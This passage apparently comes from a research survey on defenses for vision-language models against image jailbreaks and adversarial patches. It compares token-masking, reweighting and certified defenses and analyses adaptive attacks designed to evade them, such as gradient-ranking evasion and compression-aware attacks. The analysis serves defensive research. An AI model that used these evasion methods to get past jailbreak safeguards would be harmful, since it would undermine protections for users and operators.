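Here v is the vector of the last input token with the current weights, v₀ is the same vector with all weights at 1, and λ is 0.1. Reducing the first term makes a disguised harmful request look harmful again, so the model's safety training can take effect. The second term keeps v close to its original value, which limits the damage to ordinary requests. DTR then drops the tokens with the lowest weights, mainly to save time.

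On LLaVA-1.5, DTR cut the success rate of jailbreaks that combine generated pictures with adversarial perturbations from 75.3% to 2.4%. AdaShield, which changes only the text prompt, cut it to 1.6%, so stopping these jailbreaks doesn't require finding any image tokens. DTR's effect on ordinary performance varied by task. On a related model with a Llama 2 language model, the MM-Vet recognition score stayed at 50.3 while the math score fell from 29.2 to 23.8.

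Two details in Jiang and colleagues' paper suggest that DTR may work by slightly weakening many tokens rather than by removing a few critical ones. First, they report that four optimization steps are enough, and they use a learning rate of 0.01 with a variant of Adam. If both settings apply together, the weights fall by only about 0.04. Second, they found that the share of tokens dropped, from none to half, made little difference to attack success. They interpret the tokens with the lowest weights in their example as adversarial noise, but a map of relative weights would show contrasts even if all the weights were close to 1.

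Both SafePTR and DTR depend on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. That suits jailbreaks, but a model would not normally refuse to output an injected website link or a wrong reading of a street sign. GTM is broader in this respect because its score doesn't depend on whether the output is harmful.

### Suppressing one feature in every token

Horiba and colleagues built a defense for robot models that doesn't choose tokens. Using the sparse autoencoder described earlier, they picked the internal feature whose activity best matched the presence of an adversarial patch. A separate linear classifier reads the average token vector and estimates whether a patch is visible. If so, the defense changes every input token's vector to

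old vector − λzd,

where z is the feature's activity, d is its direction and λ is usually between 0.2 and 0.3. Every token gets the same correction, so the defense doesn't depend on whether the patch's influence is concentrated or spread out. The disadvantage is that it also changes tokens the patch never affected.

For π0.5, the robot completed this share of its tasks, so higher numbers are better, unlike attack success rates:

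| Patch visible | No defense | Suppression when detected | Constant suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| In 3 short intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| In 10 short intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Throughout | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The improvement from 26.0% to 32.4% recovers less than a quarter of the performance lost to the patch. With three intervals, the gain is within sampling error for 500 trials. When the patch stayed in view, suppression made performance worse even with perfect detection, so this feature can't explain the patch's whole effect. In the other cases, the defense may help partly because the robot can recover while the patch is absent.

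The detector matters as much as the choice of feature, since suppressing the feature constantly reduced success on clean images by 19 percentage points. GTM has no detector. Adding one could keep it from altering harmless images, but GTM would then miss any attack that the detector missed.

### Certified defenses against patches

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives such a proof for image classifiers attacked with a single square patch. The patch can be anywhere and contain any pixels, but the defender must set its maximum size in advance.

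GTM estimates where the attack is, whereas PatchCleanser tries every location. It slides a square mask across the image in steps of s pixels. If the patch is at most p pixels wide, at least one mask will cover it completely as long as the mask is at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, which is 2% of the area, the default settings give s = 33 and m = 64. There are 36 such masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

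PatchCleanser classifies the image under each of 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it pairs each mask that produced a minority label with every mask in the set, one at a time, and classifies the image under each pair. If all the pairs for one of these masks produce the same minority label as that mask alone, it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

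The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. At least one first-round mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the first-round labels can't all be wrong. A wrong minority label fails the second round because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the first-round mask that covers the patch passes the second round, because the patch stays covered whichever second mask is added.

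With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and certified 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the image. No stronger attack can lower the certified share while the patch stays within that limit. If the defender underestimates the patch size, the proof no longer applies. Overestimating is safer, and setting the area to four times its true value hardly affected accuracy on clean images, but fewer of them could be certified.

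The guarantee also depends on how compact the attack is. In a test on 500 images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one 2% patch but only 45.8% against two 1% patches, which alter the same number of pixels. To handle two patches, the defense has to apply masks in pairs, and certification has to check combinations of four. With a set of 36 masks, there are 58,905 combinations of four different masks. Scattering the changes further makes this approach impractical, and if an L∞ attack alters the whole image, a mask that covers every change leaves nothing to recover.

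PatchCleanser masks pixels before the encoder's self-attention can spread their effect to other image tokens, so a mask that covers the patch removes its effect completely. The guarantee requires the attack to be sparse in pixels, but it holds even if the unmasked patch would influence many tokens.

It also requires that the evidence for the correct answer not be sparse. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that with normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes a sign from others. They then trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, especially ones over the center of the sign. This raised the certified share for ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 60.0% without changing the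 defense or its proof. Similar training with masked image tokens might reduce how much GTM hurts performance on ordinary images.

Among the other successors, *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the two rounds of masking to a network's intermediate features and lets the defender trade robustness against accuracy and computing time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts the masking to images with several correct labels, and *CertMask* (2025) aims for masks with theoretically optimal coverage.

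### Certified defenses against a limited number of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*) defend against scattered adversarial pixels by classifying thousands of copies of an image and returning the most common label. Each copy keeps only a small random sample of k of the image's d pixels. They train the classifier on such copies and encode missing pixels separately so that it can tell them from black ones.

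The assumption is that the attacker changes at most ρ pixels. They can be anywhere and take any color. A copy that contains none of them looks exactly as it would without the attack. The probability that a copy contains at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attack can change the share of votes for any label by at most Δ. If the correct label's share on the clean image minus Δ is still above one half, the attacker can't change the result.

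MNIST images have 784 pixels. With 45 kept and up to 8 changed, Δ is about 0.38, so the correct label needs more than 88% of the votes. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against 8 changed pixels, with 96.7% accuracy on clean images. They estimated the vote from 10,000 random copies, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. On ImageNet, they kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels and certified half of the images against 16 changed pixels. Accuracy on clean images was 61%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

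The attacks by Botocan and colleagues also use at most 16 pixels, but a 2% patch contains 1,024, far more than this guarantee covers. A typical copy would include about 20 of the patch's pixels, so Δ would be almost 1. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that randomized ablation is therefore of limited use against patches, and that Levine and Feizi later developed a specialized version for them. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the specialized version certified 14.0% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, far fewer than PatchCleanser.

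Later work has improved the guarantee for scattered pixels or replaced the vote. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves an almost optimal bound for randomized ablation and extends it to guarantee that a label stays among the top k. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) proposes a different classifier, Box-NN, and compares its certificates with those of randomized ablation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

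*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) instead speeds up a program that checks whether changing a few pixels could fool a given classifier. Such checks are hard because the set of allowed attacks isn't convex. For example, averaging two attacks that each change one pixel can give an attack that changes two. The paper describes the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed attacks and computes bounds over it, which made the leading checker 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

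All of these methods certify labels, which are easy to compare. A vision-language model could describe the same street sign correctly in different words under two masks, so a defense would have to decide which answers agree. The whole generated answer would also have to keep the correct meaning under every mask. According to Jain and colleagues, certification is best suited to single components such as the image encoder, and guarantees remain difficult for complete models that combine images with text and generate an answer.

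## Attackers who adapt to the way tokens are selected

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers every attacker who stays within its size limit, even one who knows how the defense works. Gradient Token Masking (GTM) has no such guarantee, and most of the attacks it stopped weren't designed to get past it. An attacker who knows that GTM blanks out the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores will look for an attack that works without those tokens. If sparse influence is inherent, such an attack should be impossible or at least need a much larger perturbation.

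### An earlier defense based on attribution

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), which Tao and colleagues presented in 2018, is a precedent for doubting the first results of such defenses. It detects adversarial images in face recognition. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI first finds the neurons that respond to features people can understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then strengthens those neurons, weakens the others and runs the image again. If the network's answer changes, AmI treats the image as adversarial. The assumption is that correct answers depend on understandable features and adversarial ones don't.

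Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for attacks that aim for any wrong answer, even when the attacks took no account of AmI.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) qualifies that result by reporting that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and, with different ones, still worked against Carlini's attack. However, nobody had adapted that attack to the new settings, so this doesn't show how AmI would do against an attacker who knew them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

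GTM ranks tokens by gradient, so it can miss a token that matters but has a gradient close to zero. Suppose each token contributes tanh(u), where u is how far the attack has pushed the token. At u = 0.5, a token contributes 0.46 and the slope is 0.79. At u = 3, it contributes 0.995 and the slope is 0.01. The second token contributes more than twice as much, but its gradient is about 80 times smaller. An attack could therefore evade a gradient ranking by pushing its important tokens onto the flat part of the curve, without spreading its influence over more tokens.

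### Three adaptive attacks on Gradient Token Masking

Zhang and colleagues tested GTM against three attacks in which the attacker knows everything about the defense. The first adds a penalty to the ordinary attack loss:

loss = attack loss + λ · (average score of the tokens GTM would mask).

The penalty is meant to make the attack rely less on high-scoring tokens and more on the others, and the weight λ sets its strength. The researchers tried several values of λ and reported the most successful one.

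The second attack runs GTM at every optimization step. GTM masks the highest-scoring tokens, and the attack then changes the image so that the remaining tokens make the attacker's output more probable. If the attack begins to depend on other tokens and their scores rise, GTM masks those at the next step.

The third attack replaces GTM's all-or-nothing mask with a gradual one, so that backpropagation can also account for how the image affects the choice of tokens. This attack failed, and its loss did not fall meaningfully even after 10,000 steps.

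The first two attacks ran for 1,000 steps each on jailbreak images. The table compares their success rates with those of the ordinary attack:

| Attack | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no defense | 82.73% | 68.18% |
| Ordinary, GTM | 0.91% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on high scores, GTM | 4.55% | 26.36% |
| GTM at every step, GTM | 19.09% | 31.82% |

The best adaptive attack recovers 23% of the undefended success rate at ε = 32 and 47% at ε = 64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GTM remains partly effective. That is fair for these attacks, but there are several reasons to think a stronger one would do better.

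One reason is that the optimizer evidently missed better images at ε = 64 even without a defense. Any image that satisfies ε = 32 also satisfies ε = 64, so the best attack at the larger limit can't succeed less often. Yet the measured success rate without a defense fell from 82.73% at ε = 32 to 68.18% at ε = 64, and it was 97.27% with no limit. The optimizer probably missed better adaptive images too, since those are harder to find. The low 68.18% baseline also inflates the 47% figure. Measured against 82.73%, the adaptive attack recovered 38%.

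Chance may also have played a part. The rates are consistent with 110 attempts per test, so the two adaptive attacks differ by only six successes at ε = 64. At ε = 32 they differ by 16, which is harder to explain by chance. But the images are universal, so the 110 attempts probably combined different requests with one image or a few. Repeating the optimization from other starting points would show how much the rates vary between images.

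The failure of the gradual mask is weak evidence that GTM is robust, because a successful image could exist that this optimization method didn't find. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mask's gradient conflicts with the attack's gradient. A steep sigmoid would cause a further problem. Its slope is 0.25 at the cutoff but less than 0.01 five units away, so most tokens would contribute almost nothing to the mask's gradient. A gentler sigmoid would let more tokens contribute, but it would resemble the real mask less.

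GTM's score is a gradient, so an attacker who uses the penalty or the gradual mask must calculate how that gradient changes with the image. These second derivatives can make optimization unstable. An attacker who runs GTM at every step avoids them by treating the current choice of tokens as fixed, which may be why that attack did best.

It would also help to know how often the adaptive images succeed when GTM is switched off. If they succeed 80% of the time without GTM and 19% with it, the mask still stops most of them. If they succeed 20% of the time without it, the mask stops almost none, and most attacks fail because it is hard to produce an image that meets both goals.

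### Whether the adaptive images spread their influence

The adaptive attacks show that a jailbreak can succeed without the 5% of tokens that GTM ranks highest. Nobody measured whether these images depend on more tokens than ordinary ones do, and neither objective guarantees that they do.

The penalty depends on the size of the scores, not on how evenly they are distributed. Suppose four tokens have scores of 10, 10, 1 and 1, and GTM masks the top two. If the attacker halves all four scores, the penalty also halves, but GTM still masks the same two tokens, and their share of the total is unchanged. A penalty on the top tokens' share would prevent this, but an attacker could still hide influential tokens where the gradient is flat.

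Running GTM at every step is a stricter test, because the attack has to work after the mask is applied. But the attack could still succeed by relying on thirty tokens that rank just below the cutoff. Its influence would then be as sparse as before, but in different tokens.

Masking random tokens would help distinguish these cases. If an adaptive image needs each of thirty particular tokens, it should survive about 21% of masks that remove a random 5% of tokens (0.95³⁰). If its influence is spread over hundreds of tokens, more than it needs, it should survive nearly all of them. A high survival rate could also mean that a few tokens serve as backups for one another, so a keep-only test would be needed to tell these two explanations apart.

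When ε doubled to 64, the best adaptive attack went from about 21 successes to 35, while the ordinary attack without a defense became less successful. The adaptive attack's improvement is consistent with the view that concentration is only the default, which an attacker can avoid with a larger perturbation. Testing more values of ε would show whether adaptive attacks eventually match the undefended rate, and at what ε.

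### The adaptive test of Dynamic Token Reweighting

Jiang and colleagues also tested their defense, DTR, against an attacker who knows how it works. DTR lowers the weights of image tokens so that a disguised harmful request looks harmful to the model again. The researchers measure how far this can go with the reversal safety-relevant shift:

RSS = the largest value of (v₀ − v) · d / ‖d‖ over all token weights from 0 to 1.

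As before, v₀ and v are the last input token's vector before and after reweighting, and d is the refusal direction. In a comparison of 100 jailbreaks with 100 ordinary requests, the jailbreaks had much higher values. The adaptive attack therefore adds an L∞ perturbation that tries to lower the RSS, so that the jailbreak resembles an ordinary request. The test used 50 jailbreaks on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2:

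| Attack | Success without defense | Success with DTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32% | 12% |
| Adaptive | 68% | 18% |

With DTR, the adaptive attack succeeded only three more times out of 50 than the ordinary attack, which could be chance. The success rate with DTR was 38% of the undefended rate for the ordinary attack and 26% for the adaptive one. If the perturbation had helped the attack evade DTR, this percentage should have been higher for the adaptive attack. The perturbation seems to have made the jailbreaks stronger in general without getting around the defense.

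Jiang and colleagues attribute DTR's robustness to a trade-off for the attacker. To get past the model's safety training, an image has to move the request away from refusal, which raises the RSS and gives DTR more to reverse. Keeping the RSS low limits how far the image can move the request, so the safety training should still work.

The results for the undefended model don't fit the second half of this argument. Trying to minimize the RSS should have made the attack less successful there, but its success rate more than doubled. The attack may have failed to lower the RSS, or a low RSS may be compatible with a successful jailbreak. Jiang and colleagues report no RSS values for the adaptive images, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

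They also describe the dilemma in terms of tokens. When they removed the image tokens with the lowest DTR weights, the model refused more often. When they removed those with the highest weights, it often answered without refusing, but the answers were harmless because the picture's content was gone. The researchers infer that an attacker can't strengthen the adversarial tokens without damaging the picture's content. But this test deletes tokens inside the model instead of optimizing an image, and the argument applies only if the picture carries part of the harmful request. In many universal jailbreaks the whole request is in the text, so the attacker loses nothing if the picture becomes meaningless.

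Spreading influence across many tokens might not defeat DTR. According to Jiang and colleagues, scaling every image token to between 0.1 and 0.5 of its normal weight can also trigger refusals, although it makes the model describe harmless pictures incorrectly. A defense that can work by weakening all tokens doesn't require the attack to be sparse. An attack optimized directly for a harmful answer while DTR is running would be a harder test, and the researchers leave attacks on specific harmful tasks to future work.

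### Concentrating on the tokens that survive pruning

Token pruning for speed keeps the highest-ranking tokens, so an attacker gains by concentrating on them. The incentive is the opposite under GTM, which removes those tokens, so an attack has to succeed without them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, first tried this with an existing L∞ attack, VEAttack. It pushes the image encoder's vectors away from their clean values and normally treats all 576 tokens of LLaVA equally. The team restricted its objective to the tokens with the most attention and varied how many tokens the model kept. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on general questions about photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

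| Tokens targeted by the attack | Model keeps 16 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 16 | 44.4% | 56.0% | 60.4% |
| Top 64 | 44.7% | 48.7% | 53.2% |
| Top 192 | 45.3% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| All 576 | 49.7% | 53.5% | 55.7% |

The attack worked best when it targeted roughly as many tokens as the model kept. Against a model that kept 192, targeting only 16 was least effective, presumably because the other 176 still carried useful information. Even so, attacking those 16 high-attention tokens lowered accuracy from 73.4% on clean images to 60.4%, more than half the drop from the best attack.

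An attacker usually doesn't know how many tokens the model keeps. The team's own attack, CAGE, therefore assumes that every number K in a certain range is equally likely. It gives the token of rank r (counting from 0) a weight equal to its probability of surviving,

πᵣ = P(K > r),

and maximizes the weighted average distance between attacked and clean vectors. A second term draws attention toward the most heavily altered tokens, which makes pruning more likely to keep them.

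With perturbations of at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, CAGE was clearly stronger than VEAttack against LLaVA. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, models that kept 64 tokens had an average accuracy of 53.4% on clean images, 31.1% under VEAttack and 18.9% under CAGE. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the large effect to the small number of tokens that carry the text. On the general questions, the accuracies were 69.8%, 54.0% and 45.0%. LLaVA answers 44.3% of those questions correctly without an image, so CAGE removed almost all the benefit of the image.

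The team also varied the range of K that CAGE assumes. Since the weights add up to the average value of K, they show how many tokens' worth of weight the objective covers. This is the accuracy on the general questions, again under attack:

| Assumed range of K | Sum of weights | Model keeps 16 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps all 576 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 to 64 | 40 | 42.3% | 45.6% | 54.2% |
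| 16 to 128 | 72 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16 to 192 | 104 | 42.7% | 43.0% | 49.4% |
| 16 to 384 | 200 | 44.7% | 45.6% | 49.0% |

The last column, for the unpruned model, bears most directly on inherent sparsity. Raising the total weight from 40 tokens to 104 lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points. If only a few high-attention tokens mattered, covering more tokens shouldn't have helped the attack. But VEAttack, which weights all 576 tokens equally, left accuracy at 55.8%, so targeting every token was less effective than targeting about a hundred. In the column for 16 tokens, the differences are too small, and the accuracies too close to the no-image accuracy, for us to learn much from them.

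Concentrating the objective on some tokens can help even though an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. Each color value can be raised or lowered, but not both, and self-attention carries the effect to many tokens. A change that disrupts one token more may disrupt another less, so the attacker has to decide which tokens matter more.

Concentrating the attack matters less when the perturbation can be larger. At a limit of 4, accuracy on the unpruned LLaVA was 47.1% under VEAttack and 45.5% under CAGE. The advantage also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL without pruning, the two attacks left accuracy at 40.3% and 40.2%. This model's encoder already merges neighboring tokens, so both attacks act on a merged set. Such variation across limits and models is hard to reconcile with a general rule that attacks must be sparse.

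### Changing which tokens survive

The Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs only the image regions that the model ranks as least important. Its objective is to remove any useful information from those regions' tokens and push them above the important tokens in the ranking. Pruning then discards the important tokens, which contain the evidence the model needs. Without pruning, that evidence remains available to the later layers.

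The table shows results for LLaVA when a pruning method called FastV kept 20% of the tokens. POPE asks whether certain objects are in a picture, and MME is a broader test of perception and reasoning:

| Test | Full model, clean | Full model, attacked | Pruned, clean | Pruned, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | 97.8% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 36.3% |
| TextVQA | 88.2% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 21.6% |
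| MME | 87.1% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 48.2% |

Across models, tests and pruning methods, the full models kept 92% of their accuracy on the attacked images on average, while the pruned models lost 57% of theirs. The attack could change each color value by up to 32, a much looser limit than CAGE's, so these results don't show which attack is stronger.

A control with random noise supports the explanation that the ranking fails. Noise lowered the accuracy of pruned models, but accuracy returned almost to the clean level when the researchers forced the models to keep the tokens they would have selected from the clean image. The noisy tokens still contained enough information, so most of the harm came from keeping the wrong ones.

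Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a defense much like GTM, which removes regions by importance. Removing the highest-ranking regions raised a pruned model's accuracy on attacked images from 33.7% to 66.9%. Removing random regions raised it only to 40.4%, so the choice of regions mattered. But removing the highest-ranking regions also lowered the pruned model's accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 65.5%. With this defense, accuracy was therefore about the same with or without the attack, and most of the remaining loss came from the defense itself.

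*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FATA, an attack that lowers the attention on important tokens without changing what the tokens represent. FATA selects the 64 tokens that receive the most attention on the clean image, or 11% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens. One term in the loss reduces the attention they receive, and another keeps their vectors pointing in the same directions as before.

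The team compared four attacks on LLaVA-1.5, all limited to changes of 2 per color value. The last column covers questions that the model answers correctly from the clean image with and without pruning, and from the attacked image without pruning. It gives the share that pruning the attacked image turns into wrong answers:

| Attack | Full-model accuracy kept | Correct answers lost only after pruning |
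| --- | --- | --- |
| FATA | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| FATA without the second term | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| CAGE | 36.6% | 43.1% |

FATA's results suggest that an attacker can change the scores that rank tokens while leaving the output mostly intact. To evade GTM, an attacker would have to do something similar while preserving a wrong output, which is probably harder. FATA also manipulates attention, while GTM ranks tokens by gradient, so FATA's success doesn't imply that a similar attack would evade GTM.

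### How much the attacker's objective controls

The pruning attacks are good evidence that an attacker can choose where an attack acts and doesn't have to use one fixed set of positions. CAGE targets the tokens with the most attention and CAA targets the regions with the least, and both cause many wrong answers on LLaVA.

They provide weaker evidence that the attacker controls how many tokens an attack depends on. If a model keeps only 16 tokens, at most 16 can influence its answer after pruning, whatever the attacker does, so the pruning itself causes that sparsity. The attacks also succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, which missing information alone can cause. But a jailbreak or prompt injection has to lead the model toward particular content. The tokens that survive GTM must contain enough of the attack to do that, and spreading the attack across many tokens may be much harder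 than hiding an object.

Attention is not a reliable guide to the number either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the attacks they tested tend to disperse attention, even though CAGE is designed to concentrate its changes on high-attention tokens. They could distinguish attacked from clean images with 94% accuracy using the share of attention on the top four tokens. They warn that the same threshold may not work against other attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep that share normal.

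Other attacks spread the perturbation itself over separate parts of the image. A version of CAA for unfamiliar models adds a border and repeats one pattern in every border patch, about 30% of all patches. Attack images made with LLaVA reduced the accuracy of a pruned Qwen2.5-VL on POPE by 53%, and that of the full model by 14%. This is strong evidence that a repeated pattern can act from many places, although some border tokens may be redundant.

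Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Forbid Your Attention*, restrict changes to edges and contours to suppress the model's focus on the structure of a scene. They first separated adversarial images into phase, which largely determines where edges and shapes appear, and amplitude, which mostly captures texture and style. Images that combined the adversarial phase with the clean amplitude fooled four models about as often as the full attack, while the reverse combination fooled them much less often. Since every phase value depends on the whole image, this suggests that coordinated changes across the picture can matter, but it doesn't show how many image tokens the attack needs.

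An attack can also use several separate patches. HardPatch's four cells touch between 49 and 100 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. GTM would mask about 29 tokens, leaving at least 20 of the touched ones unmasked. Nobody appears to have tested GTM against HardPatch, so we don't know whether the attack would still work with only those tokens. *Patch-Fool* found that spreading a fixed number of changed pixels over many squares worked about as well as putting them all in one, but this was on a vision transformer used as an image classifier, without a defense that masks tokens.
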